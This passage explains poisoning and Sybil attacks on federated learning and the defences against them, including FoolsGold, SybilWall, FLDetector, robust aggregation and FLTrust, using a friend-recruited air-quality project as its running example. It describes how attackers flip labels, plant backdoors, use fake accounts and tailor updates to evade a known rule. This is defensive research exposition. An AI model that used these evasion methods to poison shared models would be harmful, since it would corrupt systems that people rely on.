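Jonas's score falls only when Mina records bad contacts. With the same penalty of 1.5, four bad contacts would lower it to 0.709, still above the threshold, and a fifth would lower it to 0.658. A newcomer with three good contacts would drop to 0.444 after a single bad one. A thief would therefore have more time to use Jonas's account than a newcomer's, because Jonas has a longer history of good contacts.

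Even this depends on Mina noticing something. She rates conversations and games, and the thief can keep those pleasant while sending false labels to the server. If the thief never writes to her, the score declines only as old interactions lose weight, just as it would if Jonas were on holiday. A project could respond faster by using evidence about the account itself. After a login from a new phone, for example, it could ask Mina to ring Jonas before counting his next update.

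*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of stolen accounts. It split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients would die. An authority had to verify each hospital before it could send updates. Verified hospitals then flipped their own labels, which from the server's side looks the same as a thief using a genuine hospital's credentials.

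The measure of damage was AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the model scored about 0.87 without an attack. When the largest hospital flipped its labels, two of three runs ended at 0.886 and 0.874, but the third fell to 0.480. When the two largest hospitals flipped their labels, the runs ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Verification did not stop these attacks, because the attackers had passed it. Taking the median of the hospitals' parameters instead of the average kept the score at about 0.89 in both cases.

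### One attacker with many accounts

An attacker who cannot steal a trusted account may instead create many fake ones, known as Sybils. With 39 honest phones in the air-quality project, an attacker needs 20 Sybils to hold more than a third of the weight, the threshold in the earlier example. Sybils also get around a limit on each client's dataset size, since an attacker who cannot claim 1,100 examples on one account can claim 100 on each of eleven.

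Fake accounts don't need real data. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), one malicious client creates fake accounts (Sybils) to amplify its poisoning and has them use artificial data, because sharing real data between accounts takes a lot of resources.

Creating an account takes almost no effort, but getting a real person to befriend it should take some. Defences based on social networks rely on this difference. They treat the network as an honest region and a fake region, joined only by attack edges, which are ties between an honest participant and a fake one. An attacker can add any number of fake accounts and connect them to each other, but the number of attack edges grows only when honest participants accept more requests from fake ones.

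SybilRank ranks accounts using the fact that few social ties connect honest accounts to fake ones. As *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) describes it, the method gives some trust to accounts known to be honest, spreads it along social ties for a small number of steps, and then divides each account's trust by its number of ties. The accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Suppose Mina, Ben, Chloe and Jonas all know each other. Three fake accounts have befriended each other, and one of them has also befriended Jonas. Mina starts with one unit of trust, and at each step every account divides all its trust equally among its contacts. The table shows trust per tie after three steps, first with this single attack edge and then with three, when each fake has befriended a different one of Ben, Chloe and Jonas.

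| Account | One attack edge | Three attack edges |
|---|---|---|
| Mina | 0.062 | 0.042 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| Jonas | 0.065 | 0.049 |
| The three fakes | 0.014 to 0.019 | 0.032 |

With one attack edge, every honest person has more than three times as much trust per tie as any fake account. With three attack edges, Mina has only 1.3 times as much. The gap also depends on the number of steps, because if trust spread for long enough, every account would have the same amount per tie.

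### How many fakes one tie lets in

SybilLimit works without a central authority or a map of the whole network. Each person starts many short random walks along social ties and registers a key at the tie where each walk ends. A verifier accepts a newcomer if one of the newcomer's walks ends at the same tie as one of the verifier's.

The number of fakes accepted depends on how often the endpoints of different people's walks coincide. In a network of $n$ people, each person starts about $\sqrt{n}$ walks of about $\log n$ steps. According to *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013), an attacker with $g$ attack edges can register keys at no more than about $g\sqrt{n}\log n$ endpoints. A verifier's walks end at only about one tie in $\sqrt{n}$, so the verifier encounters about $g \log n$ of the attacker's keys. Each attack edge therefore lets in on the order of $\log n$ fakes. The guarantee holds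 only if the number of attack edges grows more slowly than $n / \log n$.

*Follow Spam Detection based on Cascaded Social Information* (2016) gives a bound on the order of $\sqrt{n} \log n$ fakes per attack edge for SybilGuard, an older method with one long walk per person. The bounds for SybilGuard and SybilLimit leave out constant factors. If those factors were one, a network of a million people would admit up to about 14 fakes per attack edge under SybilLimit and about 14,000 under SybilGuard.

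*The Art of Social Bots* warns that both methods are highly vulnerable when an attacker compromises well-connected accounts. If the attacker takes over an account with 200 honest friends, all 200 ties become attack edges, and at 14 fake accounts per tie, the attacker could introduce 2,800.

None of this gives the air-quality project a useful guarantee on its own network of forty people, because the bounds describe large networks and even a few fakes per tie would be too many in a group this small. To get one, the project would have to run the method on a whole platform's friendship network, if the platform allowed it.

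SybilLimit also sometimes rejects honest users. The methods assume that short walks can reach any part of the honest region, but *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that this may not be true of every social network. A group of honest neighbours whose ties are mostly to each other, with one friend in the rest of the city, has the same pattern of ties as a group of fakes.

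### Ties that cost very little

The defences fail if honest people readily befriend fake accounts. According to the 2015 survey, the assumption that fake accounts have trouble connecting with real users "is not well established". Some friend requests come from strangers, and a user who collects contacts has little reason to check each request.

*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) observes that existing detectors usually assume very few attack edges. It proposes finding likely attack edges before a detector runs, using information about which users resist fake requests. In the air-quality project, a tie to Mina would then count for more if she usually declines strangers than if she accepts everyone.

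*Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) tests a detector that learns from the pattern of ties between accounts. In one experiment, every fake account had eight ties to honest users, or twenty on a network built from Facebook data. Older methods assume there are few of these ties, known as attack edges. On other artificial networks, with 10,000 accounts, the detector reached an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for an established method. A detector with an AUC of 0.62 would often rank an honest account as more suspicious than a fake one.

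Stricter entry rules can make ties harder to form. Some cryptocurrencies built on the Duniter software admit a person only if existing members certify them, and require newcomers to be within a few steps of a large enough share of well-connected members. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) proves an upper limit on the number of fakes a group of attackers can introduce, but calls this limit "rather huge". The distance rule also slows the network's growth, because a group too far from the well-connected members cannot introduce anyone, honest or fake. This would immediately affect a project that recruits friends in order to grow.

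Payment for referrals, however, rewards contributors for connecting to fake accounts. *Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems* (2012) notes that the number of Sybils an attacker can insert is proportional to the number of attack edges. Suppose the air-quality project pays two euros to each contributor and one euro to whoever referred them. If Mina accepts a request from a fake account and refers it, she and the attacker both earn money. If that tie lets in nine more fakes, the attacker has made 20 euros in contributor payments and can afford to offer Mina more than the project's one-euro referral fee. If strangers accept friend requests for as little as people in the Thai survey charged to rent out phone numbers, an attack edge might not cost much.

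### How FoolsGold compares past updates

A server can also look for fake accounts by comparing the updates that clients send. FoolsGold, which first appeared in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), is based on the assumption that Sybils with a shared goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, set aside social-network defences because an ordinary federated server has no information about social ties. A project that recruits through friends has some of this information, and could use it together with the similarity between updates.

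FoolsGold recalculates every client's weight in each round:

1. It adds up all the updates that a client has sent so far. A single update contains a lot of chance variation, which tends to cancel over many rounds.
2. It compares every pair of totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It pardons clients that happen to resemble a more suspicious one. If client $i$'s highest similarity to anyone is lower than client $j$'s, it multiplies their similarity by the ratio of the two when it scores client $i$.
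4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and rescales the results so that the best client has a score of 1.
5. It pushes high scores up and low scores down with a logit function, and uses the results as weights in the average.

For example, suppose the contributors are Ben, Chloe and two fake accounts. The fake accounts have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, 0.40 to Ben and 0.10 to Chloe. Ben and Chloe have a similarity of 0.20 to each other.

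| | Ben | Chloe | Each fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to anyone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| After pardoning | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Subtracted from 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Pardoning lowers Ben's similarity to the fakes from 0.40 to 0.16, because their highest similarity is much higher than his. It doesn't lower the fakes' similarity to each other, because their highest similarities are equal. The last step then reduces the fakes' weight to nearly zero.

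Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews. In one experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and up to nine Sybils held copies of the same images of ones, labelled as sevens. FoolsGold worked even with large numbers of Sybils, while the median and other robust rules failed once there were too many. This set-up suits FoolsGold very well, because clients that each hold a different digit send very different updates.

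The method also needs each client's history. Fung and colleagues call Sybils that leave and come back under new names "churners", and their defence is meant for Sybils that stay. Social recruitment could help because a churner would need a new recommendation each time, and Mina might notice that she keeps meeting people with the same interest in air quality.

*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) reports that defences have difficulty detecting Sybils when clients add random noise to their updates to protect their privacy. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, Sybils with the weakest ties would therefore be the hardest to detect.

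### Fakes that vary, and friends that match

Tertulino and colleagues tested FoolsGold against several kinds of fake hospital. The fake hospitals joined the ten honest ones in round 10 of 50, and each claimed to have an average amount of data. For comparison, they also tested the identity check, which rejects participants without a credential and averages the updates from the rest. The table gives the AUC at the end of training.

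| Attack | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fakes send the same random numbers | 0.568 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| 5 fakes train on flipped labels | 0.741 | 0.893 | 0.872 |
| 10 fakes train on flipped labels | 0.250 | 0.892 | 0.873 |

FoolsGold's performance barely dropped in these cases, even when half the participants were fake. It also worked when 15 fake participants sent the same random numbers and outnumbered the honest hospitals.

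Then the researchers made the fakes less alike. Each fake added its own random noise, of relative size $\sigma$, to the numbers they all shared. The expected similarity between two fakes in a round is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ the similarity is 0.92, and FoolsGold still worked. With $\sigma = 1$ it is 0.5, and five fakes brought the AUC down to 0.464. The honest hospitals resembled each other more than the fakes did, so FoolsGold gave the honest ones less weight. The fakes had about a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

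In a project that recruits friends, honest people could trigger the same error without an attacker. If the two fakes in the earlier example were replaced with Mina and Jonas, who measure the same three streets and whose update histories have a similarity of 0.90, each would end with a rescaled score of 0.11. Pardoning wouldn't help them, because both are equally suspicious.

Reducing the combined weight of two contributors who measure the same streets is partly reasonable, because plain averaging counts their duplicate readings in full. But FoolsGold reduces both weights to nearly zero, when it should keep the equivalent of one copy. If nobody else measures those streets, the model may learn almost nothing about them. Friends who use the same chatbot or make the same labelling mistake would also look like Sybils, though reducing their weight would help the model somewhat.

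Social ties could help to separate these cases, but only if the project uses them as evidence of contributors' identity, not of the quality of their updates. Mina and Jonas have friends outside the project, accounts that are years old, and phones that are sometimes in different places. Ten Sybils are more likely to have appeared in the same week and to know mainly each other. The project could reserve its phone calls for pairs whose updates match and whose ties look weak. It should then give a pair of genuine friends the combined weight of one contributor instead of no weight.

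The identity check avoids the comparison. It rejected every fake, including those that varied their updates, because they had no credentials. Hospitals have licences that an authority can verify, but most phone owners have no similar credential for measuring air quality. Tertulino and colleagues point out that the check makes creating a fake identity as hard as deceiving the authority. In a referral scheme, every participant who may recommend others acts as that authority, so creating a fake is only as hard as deceiving the most gullible of them.

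### SybilWall and training without a server

Comparing updates is harder when friends train directly with each other, because each phone sees only its neighbours' models. If two Sybils have no neighbour in common, no phone sees both of their models. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts FoolsGold to this setting in a method called SybilWall.

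Each phone always trusts its own model and compares those of its neighbours. The neighbours also pass on, at random, signed records of models from phones further away. The phone uses these records only for the comparison and does not average the distant models into its own. The chance of passing on a record falls by more than half with each step the record has travelled, so most records come from nearby.

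Werthenbach and Pouwelse distinguish three attacks by the average number of attack edges per honest participant:

| Attack | Attack edges per honest participant | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | At least 2 | Every phone has two or more fake neighbours and can compare them directly |
| Distributed | Below 2, but not close to 0 | Records from further away reveal a fake neighbour's double |
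| Sparse | Close to 0 | The influence of the few fakes fades as it passes through honest phones |

The simulation had 99 honest participants with at most eight neighbours each. They held very uneven data from four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The attackers either swapped the labels of two classes or planted a backdoor. The attack score is the share of altered test images on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

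On Fashion-MNIST, with one attack edge per honest participant, SybilWall kept the attack score for swapped labels low and had the highest accuracy of the six methods. With four attack edges each, the attack succeeded against most of the other methods but did not affect SybilWall or ordinary FoolsGold. Across all these tests, only SybilWall was consistently among the best. It did not stop backdoors completely, and with one attack edge per participant, the backdoor's score rose slowly throughout training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending training once accuracy stops improving, before the backdoor becomes effective.

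Swapped labels also did more damage when the data were more uneven, so they may be a particular risk for friends who each measure a few streets. The simulation did not test whether SybilWall wrongly treats friends as fake accounts, because it distributed the images without regard to who was connected to whom.

SybilWall relies on the attacker lacking the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil, so that all the Sybils send the same one. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that a click farm, with hundreds of real phones, could train separate models. An attacker might also add noise to parts of the model that hardly affect its predictions, much as the fake hospitals did.

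Their most unusual result is that, on MNIST, attackers with fewer attack edges got higher attack scores, both for swapped labels and for the backdoor. They varied the attack edges from 0.1 to 2 per honest participant. With a limit of eight neighbours, this means at least two Sybils at the low end and at least 25 at the high end. Additional Sybils gave SybilWall more matching models to compare, which made all the Sybils easier to find.

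An attacker who knows this would send one careful saboteur instead of 25 copies. Werthenbach and Pouwelse say that SybilWall cannot stop a single attacker, because there is no second attacker for it to resemble. They tried adding other methods to catch one. Taking the median of the half of the models that SybilWall trusted most made attacks considerably less successful, but it also made the resulting model less accurate.

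## Comparing updates to find or limit the bad ones

A server that checks for suspiciously similar updates will miss a saboteur working alone, but it can instead check for updates that differ from the honest ones. Detection methods try to identify bad contributors and remove them. Robust aggregation keeps every contributor but combines the updates in a way that limits a minority's influence. Both require access to each client's individual update, which some privacy protocols prevent.

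### Looking for a separate cluster

Flipped labels leave their clearest trace in the parameters of the class that the attacker mislabels. In the earlier example from Harbour Street, the true label pushed the model's score for "unhealthy" up by 0.3, and the flipped label pushed it down by 0.7. Tolpegin and colleagues, who ran the label-flipping experiments described earlier, built a detector on this difference:

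1. The server picks a class whose labels somebody may be flipping. If it has no suspicion, it runs the method once for every class.
2. In each round, it subtracts the shared model from each client's model and keeps only the parameters that feed directly into the score for that class.
3. It rescales the results so that every parameter has the same average and the same spread.
4. It reduces each client's list of parameters to two numbers, which are its positions along the two principal components. These are the directions in which the updates differ most.
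5. It plots the clients as points, and a separate cluster suggests poisoning.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, updates from malicious participants formed a visibly separate cluster whether those participants made up 2% or 20% of the total. The clusters stayed distinct in plots covering 190 rounds of training, even though updates normally change as a model improves. The server needed no clean test data.

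But the method only produces a plot, and Tolpegin and colleagues do not say where to draw the line between the clusters or how many honest participants would fall on the wrong side. They also gave every participant a similar mix of images, which makes honest updates look alike. In the air-quality project, a phone beside the park may hold 90 clean readings and hardly any unhealthy ones. Each clean reading pushes the score for "unhealthy" down a little, so the phone's update for that class may point in the same direction as an update from someone who flips labels.

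A later method called LFighter automatically groups the updates and discards the smaller, denser cluster, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They found that it works well only if the clients hold similar data. Social recruitment makes this rule risky, because updates from a few friends who measure the same three streets will form a small, dense cluster even without any poisoning.

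### Checking a client against its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) avoids comparing one client's data with another's. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and then measures how far off the prediction was. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, give the prediction as

$$\hat{g}_t = g_{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $g_{t-1}$ is the client's last update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the shared model since then, and $H_t$ estimates how quickly updates change as the model changes. The server calculates $H_t$ from the history of past rounds.

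If Chloe's last update to one parameter was +0.20, the model has since moved by 0.14 and $H_t$ is −0.5, the server predicts an update of +0.13. An actual update of +0.12 looks normal, while −0.40 does not. Over several rounds, the server collects the differences between predicted and actual updates and uses them to divide the clients into groups. If one group has clearly larger differences, the server removes it and restarts training.

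FLDetector targets model poisoning and may well miss someone who trains as instructed on flipped labels. As shown earlier, the push on a class's score is $y_c - p_c$, where $y_c$ depends on the label and $p_c$ is the model's prediction. If Jonas flips the same 40 labels in every round, $y_c$ stays the same and the push changes only when the predictions do, just as it would with the true labels. His updates are therefore consistent from round to round, even though they are wrong. But an honest contributor who moves to another district or records the first foggy week of autumn may suddenly look suspicious.

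The method also needs an unbroken history. Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with large systems, where the server rarely picks the same phone twice in a row. The air-quality project uses all forty phones in every round, but delegation could still break the history. If Mina passes the task to Jonas in one round and to a cousin in the next, and forwards both updates from her own phone, the updates will appear to come from one client whose behaviour has changed.

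Uneven data made the detector much worse. Khan and colleagues tested it on three image collections after adding small errors to the images or the labels. It caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where each client holds a different person's handwriting. They explain that the honest updates were further apart on FEMNIST, which made a malicious one harder to detect.

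Detection errors can also remove nearly all the benefit of repairing a poisoned model. FedRecover is designed to rebuild the model from stored updates instead of training it again. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%, and FedRecover raised it to 74%. When the detector missed 30% of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones, accuracy after recovery was only 67%. In another comparison, FedRecover reached about 76%, while training from scratch without the malicious clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

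### Rules that limit a minority

Robust aggregation does not require the server to name the culprit. Let $g_k^{(j)}$ be client $k$'s change to parameter $j$, with $n$ clients in the round. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately:

$$g^{(j)} = \operatorname{median}\{g_1^{(j)}, \dots, g_n^{(j)}\}$$

The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $m$ smallest and the $m$ largest, and averages the rest:

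$$g^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n - 2m} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} g_{(i)}^{(j)}$$

Here $g_{(i)}^{(j)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. Krum looks at whole updates instead of single parameters. It gives each client a score,

$$s(k) = \sum_{i \in N(k)} \lVert g_k - g_i \rVert^2$$

where $N(k)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to client $k$'s, and $f$ is the number of bad clients that the server expects. It then adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

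In the earlier example with ten contributors, honest training raised a parameter by 0.20 and training on flipped labels lowered it by 0.40. The table shows the result of each rule for those values and for some variations. The trimmed mean and Krum are both set to handle one bad contributor.

| The ten updates | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of +0.20, one of −0.40 | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
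| Nine of +0.20, one forged at −5.80 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Seven of +0.20, three of −0.40 | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Four of +0.20, six of −0.40 | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.18 | −0.40 |

The forged update that would ruin the mean has no effect on the other rules. They also ignore how many examples a client claims to have, so nobody can gain influence by exaggerating that number. But the trimmed mean works only if the server estimates the number of bad contributors well. With three bad contributors and $m = 1$, two bad values stay in the average. Setting $m = 3$ would restore +0.20, but the server would then drop six of the ten values in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking.

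Once bad contributors outnumber honest ones, the median and Krum do worse than the mean, because the majority alone determines their result. A project of forty phones is unlikely to have 21 saboteurs, but bad contributors can more easily form a majority on one street, as with the factory owner's three friends on Harbour Street.

The median can also fail when all contributors are honest, if only a few of them train some part of the model. If only four of the forty phones have a thermal camera, the other 36 send zeros for the thermal part. The median of all forty updates is then zero, so this part would never learn anything. The server would have to take the median over the four phones alone, and then two malicious ones could defeat it.

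### A small set of clean data

FLTrust gives the server something of its own to compare with. The server keeps a small, clean dataset, trains on it in each round and calculates its own update, $g_0$. It gives each client the weight

$$s_k = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g_k \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_k \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}\right\}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two updates, or zero if they point in opposing directions. It then shrinks or stretches every client's update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

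$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k} \sum_k s_k\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_k \rVert}\, g_k$$

FLTrust calls $s_k$ a trust score, but it has nothing to do with social ties.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (0.30, 0.40). Ben's update of (0.40, 0.30) gets a weight of 0.96. Jonas has flipped his labels and sends (−0.30, −0.40), which gets a weight of zero. Making a forged update huge does not increase its influence, because the server rescales it. The method does not depend on an honest majority, because it compares each update with one computed from the server's own data.

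It depends on the clean data instead. If an honest contributor from the ring road sends (0.40, −0.30), this update also gets a weight of zero, because it is at right angles to the server's. That could happen if the server's data come mainly from the park. The air-quality project could collect its clean data by placing a few phones beside official monitoring stations in different districts, and would need to repeat this as the seasons change.

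### When the outliers are honest

Now suppose that none of the ten contributors is poisoning the model. Seven live across the city, and their training raises the parameter by 0.20. The other three are friends who live beside the ring road, where the air really is different, and their training lowers it by 0.40. All ten should count equally, so the right answer is the mean, +0.02. The median, Krum, and a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end all give +0.20, the same result they would give without the three friends.

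The error persists over later rounds. Suppose the parameter starts at 2.00 and each phone moves it a fifth of the way towards the value that suits its own readings, which is 3.00 for the seven and 0.00 for the three friends. With the mean, the parameter settles at 2.10, the average of the ten values. With the median, it settles at 3.00, because the seven then propose no change and outnumber the friends, who still propose a lower value. The median therefore produces a model that suits the rest of the city but is wrong on the ring road, which may be where people most need a warning.

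*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) points out a similar problem with excluding clients that have low-quality data. An honest client whose data are partly poor can look malicious, but it may also hold examples of classes that few other clients have. Excluding it protects the model from the poor data but also removes those rare examples.

Recruiting through friends makes honest outliers more likely to arrive in groups. FoolsGold, the Sybil defence described earlier, would penalise the three ring-road friends because their updates resemble each other, and taking the median would discount those updates because they differ from everyone else's. The project could avoid some of these errors by comparing phones only with others in the same district, where the ring-road friends' updates would be normal. But an attacker needs fewer phones to dominate a smaller group, and the updates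 from the factory owner's three friends would also look normal for Harbour Street.

### The limit that uneven data set

The three ring-road friends sent the same numbers as the three saboteurs in the earlier table. A server that receives only the updates has to treat both groups alike, even though the right answer is +0.20 if the three are saboteurs and +0.02 if they are honest.

| Result of the rule | Error if the three are saboteurs | Error if the three are honest |
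|---|---|---|
| +0.20 (median) | 0 | 0.18 |
| +0.11 (halfway) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| +0.02 (mean) | 0.18 | 0 |

The two right answers differ by 0.18, which is the share of doubtful contributors (0.3) multiplied by the gap between the groups (0.60). Every rule is therefore off by at least half that, 0.09, in one of the two cases. This unavoidable error grows with either the share or the gap.

Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned clients. Let $\xi$ be the furthest that any honest client's gradient (the slope of its error) can lie from the honest average, and $A$ the furthest that any poisoned client's can. For every method whose result does not depend on who is honest, there are cases in which

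$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(w_t) \rVert^2 \ \geq\ c\,\delta^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $f$ is the average error of the honest clients and $\nabla f$ is its slope, which would be zero if training had reached the best model for them. The right-hand side does not contain $T$, so more rounds of training cannot remove this error. It disappears only if nobody is poisoning, if the poison has no effect, or if all honest clients hold equivalent data.

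They also set a limit on what any robust rule can promise. Call a rule $\rho$-robust if its result is never further from the honest average than $\rho$ times the distance of the most unusual honest update. No rule can do this when half the clients are bad. Below that,

$$\rho \ \geq\ \min\left\{\frac{\delta}{1 - 2\delta},\ 1\right\}$$

With one bad phone in forty, the lower limit on $\rho$ is about 0.03. If all ten people who joined through friends are bad, it is 0.5. When a third or more of the phones are bad, it is 1, so the result may be as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest phone's update.

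The proof covers methods that have no information about who is honest, and Peng and colleagues write that this includes all practical algorithms. A project that recruits through friends may know more. It can call Jonas, lend him a checked sensor, or compare one of his readings with a monitoring station. From any of these, the project could learn whether the three unusual contributors live beside the ring road or work for the factory, which it can't learn from any calculation on the updates.

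### When the plain mean does better

Peng and colleagues also show that robust rules can be worse than federated averaging's ordinary mean. Their result holds when poisoned clients change only labels and otherwise train as instructed, every client has the same number of examples, and a poisoned client's gradient differs from the honest average by at most $A$.

They prove the last condition for a simple classifier and observe it in experiments with neural networks. It is plausible because $y_c - p_c$ always lies between −1 and 1, so a false label can push a score in the wrong direction, but no harder than a true label could.

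Under these conditions, the error that remains after long training with the mean is of the order $\delta^2 A^2$. For a robust rule it is of the order $\rho^2 \xi^2$, so it grows with the differences between honest clients. If those differences are about as large as the effect of the poison, the bounds compare as follows:

| Rule | Order of the remaining error | Relative to the mean with 10% poisoned | Relative to the mean with 30% poisoned |
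|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2 \xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2 \xi^2 / (1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Lowest possible | $\delta^2 \xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns leave out constant factors and compare upper limits, so they show a tendency but do not predict a real model's accuracy. An earlier conference version of the paper assumed each client uses all its data for every update. The extended version allows random batches and reaches the same conclusion.

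Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels. When MNIST digits were spread evenly among the clients, the robust rules did better than the mean with the simplest classifier. When CIFAR-10 photographs were spread mildly unevenly, the mean was among the best methods and the trimmed mean was the worst. The mean clearly did best only in the most uneven split, where each client held all the images of one class. Even then, its accuracy was well below that of a model trained without poisoning.

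Trimming fails in that division because it discards a change that only one client makes. Suppose one of ten clients has all the images of ships, and a parameter matters only for those images. That client raises the parameter by 0.90 and the other nine leave it alone. The mean change is 0.09, so the model slowly learns about ships. The median is zero, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. The same would happen if only one contributor recorded sea fog.

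The ten-hospital experiment by Tertulino and colleagues seems to contradict this, since their median held up against flipped labels while the average collapsed in several runs. However, the hospitals differed in size, and the largest ones flipped their labels. Federated averaging gives larger hospitals more weight, while the median counts each hospital once. Peng and colleagues assume equal sizes, which rules out that advantage. A project could therefore try limiting each contributor's weight before giving up on the mean.

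The result also depends on contributors being unable to forge updates. One forged value of −5.80 reversed the mean in the earlier table. A mean with equal weights is a reasonable choice against careless friends and amateur label flippers if the air-quality app can confirm that it is running unmodified on a genuine phone, but a poor choice if anyone can send whatever numbers they like. Because Peng and colleagues measured overall accuracy, their experiments do not show which rule would better protect a single street from the factory owner.

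### Attackers who know the rule

A robust rule has to accept the normal variation among honest updates. An attacker who knows the rule can stay within that variation and push in the same harmful direction in every round. The attacker can make larger harmful changes when the honest clients differ more.

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with 20 of 100 clients malicious, varying how unevenly the images were spread among clients. Without an attack, accuracy was 88% with the less uneven data and 86% with the more uneven data. An attack designed for the trimmed mean lowered these figures to 80% and 59%. A stronger attack, which adjusted itself to the data in every round, lowered accuracy with the more uneven data to 51%. Without an attack, the greater unevenness lowered accuracy by only two points, but it made the first attack more than three times as damaging.

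The results also depended on the images. With the same share of malicious clients, the first attack lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. A rule that looks safe on MNIST's handwritten digits may therefore not be safe on other images.

FLDetector also failed when Khan and colleagues attacked it with updates designed to match its predictions. The table shows the results for federated averaging when 20% of clients are malicious.

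| Dataset | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% |

At these rates, the detector removed about 14 of the 80 honest clients and about seven of the 20 malicious ones on CIFAR-10. Wrongly accusing 14 people in a project built on friendship would also do harm that accuracy figures don't measure.

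Unless Khan and colleagues say otherwise, the attackers in these tests had the considerable advantage of seeing every honest client's update and knowing which rule the server used. A saboteur in the air-quality project would see only the shared model and their own data. But the rules are public, and Sun and colleagues showed with the generated images described earlier that an attacker can produce inconspicuous updates by changing only the data.

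Average accuracy can also hide which classes are harmed most. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, one class had ten times as many training images as any other. The attack lowered accuracy on that class from 86% to 64%. Average accuracy across all ten classes, weighted equally, fell from 52% to 27%, so the rarer classes lost proportionally more. If most of the project's readings are of clean air, overall accuracy will mainly measure how well the model recognises clean air, and only slightly how well it still recognises unhealthy air.

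### Starting from a few people known to be honest

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest method in this group, assumes that at least two clients are known to be honest, which may be true in a project with social ties. The server reduces all updates to two dimensions and uses the distances between the known honest clients' updates to set how close together honest updates should be. It keeps the cluster around those clients' updates and, provisionally, any isolated points.

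Isolated updates may be honest outliers, so a small neural network then generates artificial updates along the edge of the honest cluster. If an isolated update is close enough to an artificial one, it joins the cluster. Otherwise, the server discards it. The server then removes the artificial updates and averages the remaining real ones without weighting them. Zhang and colleagues do not weight by dataset size because clients can lie about it.

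EnCAgg was compared with other methods under three kinds of model poisoning. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an attack that makes small changes in a harmful direction. There were 20 clients, and each malicious client decided in every round whether to attack or behave normally. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
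| Mean | 82.0 | 37.1 | 16.8 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 16.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 16.7 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 17.2 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| FLGuardian (groups updates layer by layer) | 81.4 | 80.4 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

With two malicious clients out of 20, the median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than no defence. The median also lowered accuracy by 20 points when nobody attacked. FLTrust does better against cruder attacks, and kept 79.4% accuracy against one of them when 60% of clients were malicious, but it doesn't stop small changes that preserve an update's general direction.

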